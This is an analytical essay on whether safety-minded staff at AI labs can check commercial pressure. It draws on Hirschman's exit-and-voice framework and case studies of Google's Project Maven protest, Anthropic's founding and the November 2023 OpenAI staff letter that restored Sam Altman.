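# Safety-motivated employees as a check on commercial pressure inside AI labs

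## How employees can restrain an AI company, and how to tell whether they have

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while Google DeepMind is part of Google. They sell access to their models. Individuals pay a monthly fee for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses pay by usage to build the same models into their own software. The word "lab" dates from when these organisations mostly did research. OpenAI, for example, started in December 2015 as a non-profit. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that real laboratories do not have hundreds of millions of users, hire many lobbyists or compete for tens of billions of dollars in outside investment.

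Commercial pressure comes from the need for revenue, from investors and from competitors, and it pushes labs to release models sooner and with less caution. By early 2025 training a single model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. Few organisations can pay that out of their own sales, so most labs depend on investors, or on a large technology company that supplies the computing power, and those backers expect a return. If testers ask for three more months with a finished model, the lab earns nothing from it during that time, and a rival may release something better. Safety and sales often align, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data. They conflict when caution costs the company money and mostly benefits people who are not its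 customers.

Labs also employ people whose job is to make the models less dangerous. Some do alignment research, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Others test models for harmful abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or write the company's rules for releasing them. Many took the job because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want people who worry about that to work at the labs. Plenty of engineers outside the safety teams feel the same way, so a safety-motivated employee here means anyone who works at a lab largely to reduce the harm AI could do. These employees act as a check when they make leadership do something it would not otherwise have done. Safety research that leadership would have funded anyway does not count as a check, though it may be very valuable.

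### Voice and exit

The standard vocabulary here comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Managers can tell from exits that something is wrong, but not what. People who protest can explain the problem, but protesting takes effort and managers can ignore it. Hirschman thought exit and voice often compete, because people complain less when leaving is easier. He also thought loyalty can keep people from leaving long enough to try voice first.

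He mostly had customers and members in mind. Employees are in a weaker position because, while a customer loses little by complaining, an employee has to complain to the people who decide on pay and promotion, and they may see the complaint as disloyalty.

Gehlbach, a political scientist, recast Hirschman's argument as a formal game. In it, exit involves a loss, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that members can accept. Voice takes effort, but it gives members a share of the surplus, which is what the two sides gain when nobody leaves. Applied to a lab, this suggests that a threat to quit works only if leadership would lose something when staff left, and that staff without a voice should expect just enough concession to keep them from quitting.

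Employees who use voice can also lose their influence. Wechsler (2013), in *Albert Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, applied Hirschman's book to local government and described what Hirschman called the "official dissenter", a member of the team whose accepted role is to disagree. The dissenter agrees to play by the rules and keep the argument private, and so gives up the most effective tool available, the threat to resign in protest. A safety team could drift into this position without anyone planning it, with its objections recorded in the minutes while launches go ahead.

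Resigning in protest does not reliably work. Most of the ethics commission in Jackson County, Missouri, resigned in 2009 after county legislators exempted themselves from its jurisdiction, and Wechsler found that this had little effect. In 1996 most of Kentucky's legislative ethics commission and its executive director quit in protest, and the programme continued under a new director. Part of Wechsler's explanation is that resigning works best when people can leave for a rival organisation, and a local government has no rivals. AI researchers can join a rival, so losing them does a company more harm, but their skills may just move to a company that is no more careful.

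### Five sources of leverage

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers, and credited their successes to a coherent shared culture and strong bargaining power. The Brookings essay, written five years later, goes further, claiming that AI staff "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history". The two judgements rest on overlapping reasons, namely scarce skills, inside knowledge, influence over hiring, the threat of leaving together, and public credibility. Each of these depends on conditions that may not hold.

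People most often attribute AI employees' power to their scarcity. Belfield opened with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to go around. Belfield used a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power depends on how much you can make the other side lose by refusing to agree and how well you can bear your own losses. At the time, AI specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. By early 2025, standout researchers were getting $5 million or more. One technologist told the Brookings author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the author added that the number had since grown.

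Scarcity helps safety, though, only if the people who object are the ones the lab cannot do without. A company that badly needs engineers to keep a large cluster of chips running may not be short of people who write risk assessments. Belfield also expected the supply of talent to rise, and noted that a move from research towards routine implementation would make staff easier to replace. Estimates of the size of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000.

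Staff also see things that outsiders do not, such as test results, release schedules and shortcuts. This lets them catch a flaw early and tell leaders which fixes would help and which would backfire. But raising a concern internally will not change much if leaders have already read the test results and decided to go ahead. Outside the company, an employee can become a whistleblower, disclosing wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. This works only if the employee is free to talk and somebody who hears them can act. Belfield counted the wide use of non-disclosure agreements, which can bind people even after they leave, among the main factors favouring employers.

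Employees can also influence hiring. Researchers interview candidates, recommend friends, and tell people, honestly or not, what the company is like. The Brookings author suggested that researchers use this influence to resist the urge at some labs to hire only "true believers". The influence works slowly and weakens as the company grows. It also depends on the candidates the company most wants caring about its safety record. And it can help the company, because a respected safety researcher who stays makes the employer more attractive to recruits, even if they criticise it in meetings.

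The most dramatic threat employees can make is to leave together. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he came back, though they were demanding his return, not more caution. Such a threat is stronger when more people join it. Suppose meeting a demand would cost the lab C, n people threaten to leave, each departure would cost r in money and delay, and leadership thinks the chance that they will really leave is p. Giving in is cheaper when p × n × r is greater than C. For example, using invented figures, if the demand is a delay costing $100 million and each departure costs $5 million, leadership breaks even at twenty people if it is certain they will leave, and at forty if it thinks the chance is 50%. Real losses probably rise faster than this, because a team that has lost two-thirds of its members may not function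 at all.

So the threat has to be large and believable, and the people making it need to trust each other to follow through. Anyone who acts alone bears all the consequences and achieves little. Equity also discourages protest, because many staff hold a stake in the company that they may partly forfeit by leaving early and that loses value if their protest does real damage. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, against 5% of technology workers overall. The 16% figure is striking, but it counts people who left individually.

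Finally, employees' public credibility rests on their expertise and on having something to lose. Belfield compared the AI community to what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow, such as the nuclear strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These experts are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain and when they are more united than their opponents. A warning from forty researchers is much less persuasive if forty of their colleagues say the model is fine. The effect of a warning also depends on how much the company needs public goodwill. Belfield noted that Google is more exposed to bad publicity than Palantir, because Google depends on the public using its services and Palantir sells to a few large clients.

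Belfield also described staff as veto players, people whose agreement a change requires. On military AI, he suggested, managers and the US government seem to have believed they were in a two-player game until employees became a third player. The idea fits some demands much better than others. Staff who oppose a new project can refuse to build it, but those who want more testing are asking leadership to spend money, and refusing to work does not obviously achieve that. Stopping the release of a finished model is harder still, because most of the labour is already done and only a few people are needed to release it. The Brookings author, though enthusiastic, conceded that perhaps no employee could single-handedly stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets.

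### Reasons to doubt it

The simplest objection is that employees who leave can be replaced. People have resigned from labs after finding they could not affect the company's direction, and as the Brookings author noted, others will take their places. Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed how this can silence employees even when all of them privately prefer a different policy. If the company replaces anyone who dissents with somebody compliant, the harmful policy goes ahead anyway, so each employee has a reason to keep quiet.

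Kovarik's own footnote contains the best answer. The company can replace an employee who refuses, but the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them already, and the change causes delay. He recommended not complying. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes safety researchers taking these jobs at all, but it also argues that treating the choice purely as an individual's decision can be limiting. Ten people who each think they make no difference may together make a large one. Still, leadership can accept the delay and the weaker replacements and carry on, and the formula above predicts when it will.

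The employees most worried about safety may be the first to leave. Hirschman saw this in schools, where the parents who care most about quality move their children elsewhere and the school loses the people who would have fought for it. Something similar may happen at AI labs. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, replying to Kovarik, guessed that many people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often get stressed and leave. leogao also said that the vast majority of the staff did not take that risk seriously. This is one insider's impression, though leogao has no evident reason to exaggerate. According to leogao, most of those who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. leogao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated.

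But exit sometimes prompts voice. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993, after the fall of East Germany, where the mass departures of 1989 had moved people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Departures from a lab can also move the remaining employees to speak up if they share the complaint and hear about it. Leavers can also found a competitor, as the group that quit OpenAI to start Anthropic did, and the Brookings author thought such firms put pressure on the ones their founders had left. But if leogao is right about what most of the remaining staff believe, departures may not move many of them to speak up.

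Kovarik's main argument goes further, because it doesn't require anyone to leave or be careless. He imagined a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no effect otherwise, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. To a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. If its value tracks its market share, it loses a tenth of its value on average by gambling and a fifth by choosing the safe option, so it gambles. Its employees may not stop it. Their estimates of the danger vary, and a hiring process that favours less worried people will fill the company with staff who sincerely think the gamble is safe. Or recognising the danger may require knowing three facts, each held by a different team that rarely talks to the others. Nobody has to plan any of this, because firms that happen to work this way tend to do well.

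He offered the list as proof that such a thing could happen, and said he did not know which mechanisms matter most or whether their overall effect might favour responsible behaviour. leogao doubted that compartments explain much at OpenAI, and gave more weight to ordinary big-company habits, such as promoting people for work that is obviously useful to the company. Alignment research therefore gets a boost when it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. The mechanisms also have drawbacks for a lab. Screening out worried applicants, for example, shrinks an already small hiring pool. Another commenter suggested, more charitably, that good people may go along with risk because they honestly believe the world is safer if their company survives, since its replacement would be worse. The commenter also found it worrying that people at so many labs believe this about their own.

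The last objection implies that employees hardly matter. Hermle argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier, because building the best models takes enormous computing power that only profit-driven backers can pay for. Those backers will not invest billions in a lab that might withhold a finished model for altruistic reasons, so such a lab would lose its funding to a less scrupulous one. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* states bluntly that when profit conflicts with a company's internal principles, "profit will win every time". It does not treat this as regrettable, on the grounds that profit and the common good align in most cases.

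Hermle's argument proves less than it appears to. Investors put billions into OpenAI while its structure capped their returns, and into Anthropic, whose legal form lets directors weigh a public benefit against profit. (OpenAI has since dropped the cap, which supports Hermle.) More importantly, a company that maximises profit has to keep the staff who earn it. If those staff will leave over safety, some safety is good business, for the same reason that high salaries are. Hermle's argument therefore implies a limit on what employees can win. Leadership should be willing to concede up to roughly what it would cost to lose them, which may not be enough to change a decision worth billions.

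### Telling a check from a coincidence

None of this settles what happens in practice, and having decent staff is poor evidence of how a firm behaves. Leadership's actions are better evidence, and there are four questions to ask about them.

Four questions help show whether employees restrained a company. The first is whether leadership opposed the demand, because if managers already wanted the change, staff did not restrain them. The second is whether the company gave up money, speed or market position by granting it. A statement of principles takes a few days to draft, while a cancelled contract or a late launch loses revenue. The third is whether the change lasted. Nobody outside can compel a lab to keep an internal policy once its leaders find it inconvenient, and a promise they abandon after a year restrains them for a year at most. The fourth is whether something else could explain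 the change. A regulator, a lawsuit, a nervous customer or an engineering delay can produce the same result in the same week, and both sides have reasons to misremember the cause, since organisers like to claim a victory and executives like to present a concession as their own idea.

Suppose two hundred employees sign a letter asking for independent testing before a launch, and the company postpones the launch by a month. The letter appears to have restrained the company if the chief executive had argued against the delay in writing, a competitor gained customers during that month, and the next model went through the same testing. It doesn't appear to have done so if the servers were not ready anyway.

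Outcomes then fall into four grades:

- A changed decision: leadership cancels, delays or alters something it had planned to do.
- A new procedure, such as a review committee or a reporting channel. It may shape later decisions, or it may sit unused.
- Information made public, which lets outsiders act even if the company does nothing.
- Nothing.

The test misses influence that employees have before any protest. In Gehlbach's model, a sensible leader prevents departures by adjusting policy in advance. If that happens at a lab, there is no letter, resignation or news story. For example, an executive might quietly drop a risky plan because the research team would hate it, and outsiders would never know. The public record therefore probably understates this kind of influence. It may overstate the influence of protests, because a protest followed by a concession makes a better story than a concession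 that was coming anyway.

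## Early cases: Google's Maven protest in 2018 and the departures that founded Anthropic

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon drone contract after thousands of its employees protested. The case is easier to check than most because someone leaked emails in which Google's managers discussed the contract months before any employee objected to it.

### Project Maven

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the department wanted software that would pick out objects in the footage. One purpose was to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State, according to The Intercept (2018). Google joined the project that September for 18 months through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

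The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails in which Aileen Black, a defence saleswoman, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million. Google's share was $15 million over 18 months. Black also wrote that spending on the programme should grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept read this as a forecast of Google's revenue, though she could equally have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $111 billion in 2017, so Google's share was worth around 0.01% of a year's revenue, and $250 million would have been about 0.2%.

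The managers cared more about what Maven might lead to. Black linked it to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, which became the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google's cloud business needed to win such work, and called this "priceless".

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the deal was "only" worth $9 million. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war" (The Washington Times, 2018). The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy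 that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

By June, more than 4,000 employees had signed the protest letter, roughly 4% of the workforce (Fortune, 2021). About a dozen resigned. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) describes one who had grown steadily less impressed with how managers treated people's concerns. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract.

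On 1 June Greene told the cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). People at the meeting said she called the backlash bad for the company, as Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) relayed. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build four kinds of AI:

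- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Staff got less than they had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract, but on the day the principles were published, Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". That left engineers with nine more months of Maven work. The letter had also asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but Pichai's post listed military recruitment and training among the work that Google would continue. It is also unclear whether the new rule on weapons would have excluded Maven, since Google had insisted all along that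 the software was not for offensive use.

### Did the staff cause it?

Leadership plainly wanted the contract. The sales team had competed for it for five months, in what Black called a race among "AI heavyweights", and Greene defended it in public and in private until the end of May. Other explanations for Google's withdrawal are weak. No regulator or court had intervened, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped lead Maven, later said the Pentagon had been "very pleased" with the results. Bad publicity mattered, and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, had warned in the emails that the press would seize on the contract. But the staff revolt generated much of that publicity, and Google seems unlikely to have dropped the work without the revolt.

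How much Google gave up is harder to estimate. The signed contract was worth a trivial amount to the company. If replacing a specialist cost even $1 million, fifteen more resignations would have cost Google as much as the whole contract brought in, so conceding was probably cheaper. The possible follow-on work was worth much more, but Google might not have won it.

Including the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI cloud contract probably overstates how much staff pressure cost Google. In October 2018, four days before the deadline, Google announced that it would not bid, saying it couldn't be sure the contract would fit its AI principles. But its statement, in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, also said that parts of the contract required government certifications Google did not have. Google had also wanted the Pentagon to split the work among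 several companies, as Detrick (2018) pointed out in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*. Either problem might have ended the bid even without the principles. Detrick added that some people wondered why the principles ruled out JEDI while Google went on developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had started Maven, said Google's withdrawal could put Americans at risk, and other officials attacked the company for leaving the programme while still working in China. After that criticism, managers had reason to think carefully before conceding to staff again.

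### How long it lasted

Maven continued without Google's engineers. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Google's new internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept (2019). Kovarik's worry, described above, was that a company can replace an employee who refuses. Here the Pentagon replaced Google, so the protest changed what Google's staff built far more than what the Pentagon got.

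By that November, Walker was calling the withdrawal a "discrete" decision that did not mean Google was unwilling to work with the Defense Department, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019). This was consistent with the principles, which had never excluded cybersecurity or health care. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that it was worth $9 billion and would carry data classified up to top secret. The Navy placed orders with Google under the same contract in December 2025 (Gamboa and Nguyen, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*, 2025).

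The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google rewrote its principles and removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. According to Fortune (2025), when a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the promises. The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. It kept two ideas from the 2018 list, respect for international law and the weighing of benefits against risks, but replaced the flat prohibitions with case-by-case assessment. Demis Hassabis, who in 2019 had told AI researchers to vote with their feet, was one of the post's two signatories.

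Staff had no way to hold Google to the old text. Google's *AI Principles* had said that the list of excluded applications "may evolve", and no contract or law required Google to keep it. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that the blog post did not admit the change, and that the closest it came was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

Protest had also become harder to organise. The 2018 signers had found each other on tools that Google owned and could switch off. In spring 2026, staff objected to a new deal that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks, but management held firm. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said the company had learned from that episode to shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also blamed layoffs for making protest harder. Her account appears in *Employee revolt once forced Google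 to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), by a Fortune reporter who shares her surname.

Maven passes the test on leadership's opposition and on the cause, but does less well on cost and duration. The protest changed a decision and led to an ethics review, which later approved the firm that took over the work. Maven is also weaker evidence about safety than its fame suggests, because the signers could refuse to build what they objected to, an option not open to staff who want a finished model held back.

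### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which ChatGPT descends. At the end of 2020, he left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They did not circulate a petition before leaving, or at least none became public.

When OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020, it said that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, that the group's new project would probably focus more on research than on products, and that OpenAI supported the move. It did not mention a dispute over safety.

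Amodei has since described his departure differently. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a later interview, summarised by The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreement. He had also found that even the head of the GPT-3 project did not control the decisions that mattered to him, on governance, safety studies and how to release models. In June 2026 he asked, "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision", as Business Today (2026) quoted him. This fits Hirschman's account of exit, since Amodei had concluded that voice was useless and had somewhere else to go.

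The founders also had less principled motives. In 2026 the Greek newspaper To Vima published an account in which they left over safety but also after struggles for power and credit. According to a timeline in The Decoder, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders disputed control of the language-model projects in 2018 and 2019, and Amodei felt sidelined afterward. The desire for power is hard to separate from concern about safety, since someone who thinks the leaders are careless has a good reason to want their power. Amodei's version deserves some skepticism because Anthropic sells itself as the safer company and benefits from a founding story about safety. OpenAI's version does too, because companies rarely disclose that their head of research has stopped trusting them.

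OpenAI lost several experienced safety people at once. Besides the Amodeis, Anthropic's founders included Chris Olah, known for research into what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. OpenAI could hire replacements, and in early 2021 it brought in Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment research. The founders' influence was probably harder to replace, because they had built the company's most important model and managers had to listen to them more than to a new safety hire. Those who stayed lost their most senior allies, as Hirschman saw happen when the most demanding parents left a school.

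### Exit as a new competitor

Employees who leave to found a rival put more lasting pressure on their old employer than most who resign, because it must then compete with them for staff, customers and investment. They can also set policy themselves instead of pleading for it. But a frontier lab needs a great deal of money. By 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, so its founders faced commercial pressure at their new company too.

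People disagree about whether Anthropic's founding eased the race between labs or added another competitor. The best evidence that it eased the race is Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Claude. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude reached the public in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is a real commercial sacrifice. A careful competitor can also give safety researchers somewhere else to work, which makes it harder for OpenAI to ignore its staff, and this is the kind of pressure the Brookings author had in mind.

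But Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot may not have slowed anybody else. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed ChatGPT out within weeks after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic sped up its rival without releasing anything, because OpenAI could not know that Anthropic intended to wait. OpenAI also faced strong competition from Google, and might have launched at about the same time if Anthropic had never existed. Still, a well-funded extra lab run by people who had built GPT-3 is unlikely to have made OpenAI feel less hurried.

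The exit scores badly on the four questions as a check on OpenAI. Amodei's account implies that leadership opposed what he wanted, though OpenAI's does not. There is no sign that OpenAI gave up money or speed to keep the group or win it back, so there was no apparent concession that could last. OpenAI kept investing in alignment, but it had reasons to do so even if no one had left. On the scale of outcomes, the founders got nothing from OpenAI.

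The departing employees did create a company that sometimes behaves differently. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it allow use for "all lawful purposes", a term OpenAI and Google both accepted. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, Nolan reported, and Anthropic went to court over the label. These consequences were far more serious than what Google risked over Maven. However, Anthropic's leaders themselves chose to refuse, and OpenAI signed its own deal after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

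## The November 2023 staff letter that brought Sam Altman back

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and the board gave in the next day. They went further than Google's employees, who had argued with their managers, but did not leave as Anthropic's founders had. Their success is awkward for anyone who hopes that staff will make labs more careful, because they defeated the body that OpenAI had created to put its mission ahead of profit.

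That body was the board of the original non-profit. In 2019, OpenAI needed outside money and added a for-profit company with capped returns for investors. The non-profit's board controlled both. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it noted that most directors were independent and owned no shares. Those directors would therefore lose no money from a decision that cost investors billions. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

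By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were McCauley, Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

### The case the board kept to itself

Much of the evidence about the firing comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and the company of abandoning the non-profit's mission. Most of the people involved in the firing testified under oath. The jury sided with Altman in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

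Sutskever testified in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

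In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and saw no point in giving him feedback. The directors already had their own complaints. They had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Toner said Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says, for example, that Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

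The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before they acted, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. They were probably right, but the secrecy meant that no manager had agreed to defend the decision, and most employees had never heard the complaints.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had fired him. Karen Hao tells the story in *Empire of AI*, which is based on interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, summarises Hao's account.

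The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The board gave no example. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman quit the same day. By evening three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

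Over the weekend, executives pressed the board to reverse itself or resign. In one meeting they argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the non-profit's purpose, since the company was only a means of achieving it, but it was a terrible thing to tell people who worked there. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

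Sutskever recalled that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but said the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

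On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. That night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest up to $13 billion in OpenAI, committed the same day to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them at a new research subsidiary.

The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signers accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company" and of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. They objected to the way the board had fired Altman, to its replacing Murati within two days, and to the remark about the company's destruction. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's subsidiary, and that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met three demands, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees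 may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced:

- every current director resigns
- two new independent directors take the lead on the board, with Bret Taylor and Will Hurd suggested as candidates
- Altman and Brockman return

Early reports counted more than 500 signatures, and the version that Silicon Republic described had 599. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the count on Tuesday at no fewer than 725 of about 770. Both counts are well over 90% of staff. Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the firing, and the letter he signed called for his own resignation from the board.

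The remaining three directors held out through Monday and gave in on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, joined by the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers and by Bret Taylor, a technology executive whom the letter had suggested. The staff did not get everything, since one of the directors who had fired Altman kept his seat and Altman did not immediately regain his. Taylor became chairman and wrote on 30 November that he intended to step away once the transition was finished (Taylor, 2023). He was still chairman in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

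### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's staff made about as strong a threat as any workforce could, both in how many threatened to leave and in the damage their leaving could have done. If 97% of employees had left, OpenAI would have had too few people to run its models, let alone train new ones, and hiring replacements one at a time would have been pointless.

It is less clear whether they would really have gone. The letter's wording was hedged, and The Irish Times cited a person with direct knowledge of the talks as saying that the board was still prepared to test the threat on Monday night. But Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to believe. People who resign in protest normally give up a salary, their colleagues and the project they care about. OpenAI's staff could keep most of that by moving to Microsoft together. Other companies were recruiting too, and Salesforce's chief, Marc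 Benioff, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Wechsler thought protest resignations in local government fail partly because officials have no rival employer to join, but Microsoft was willing to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

The offer also weakened the board's reasons for holding out. A director might have believed that OpenAI under Altman was dangerous enough that closing it would be better. Closing it would at least have slowed development if the staff had dispersed, but if they had all gone to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems under the same leader, with no non-profit board above them. Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission made much less sense once Microsoft was ready to hire the whole workforce.

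The board could have used its 52 pages of material to try to persuade employees. Publishing it would have been difficult, because most of the screenshots came from Murati, who became interim chief executive and then signed the staff letter. The evidence was also weaker than it looked. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on what Murati told him without checking it with the other executives the memo named. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that month, had gone through the safety review that one of the memo's accusations concerned. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Still, almost any specific explanation would have been better than a single sentence about candour, which staff could neither assess nor defend to each other.

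Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were also trying to arrange Altman's return, and others were exploring legal action. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman whichever company he ended up in. Fortune (2023) pointed out that his return suited Microsoft, since absorbing OpenAI's staff might have attracted antitrust regulators. The investors might eventually have won without the letter, but the independent directors had no shares to lose, had ignored investors all weekend, and gave in only after nearly the entire staff had signed. Microsoft's offer would also have mattered little if only Altman and a few friends had taken it. It seems fair to credit the staff with the reversal and Microsoft with making their threat to leave believable.

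### Why they signed

Nobody has published a survey of the signers, so the evidence about their motives comes from a few named people, most of whom have a reputation or a lawsuit that could affect what they say. The fact that nearly everyone signed is also weak evidence of motive, because employees would have signed the same letter whether they admired Altman, were furious with the board, feared for the company or wanted to sell shares.

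Some employees were certainly loyal to Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and two others resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything and before large numbers of their colleagues had threatened to leave. Hirschman thought loyalty kept people from leaving an organisation, but here loyalty to a person made people willing to leave it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

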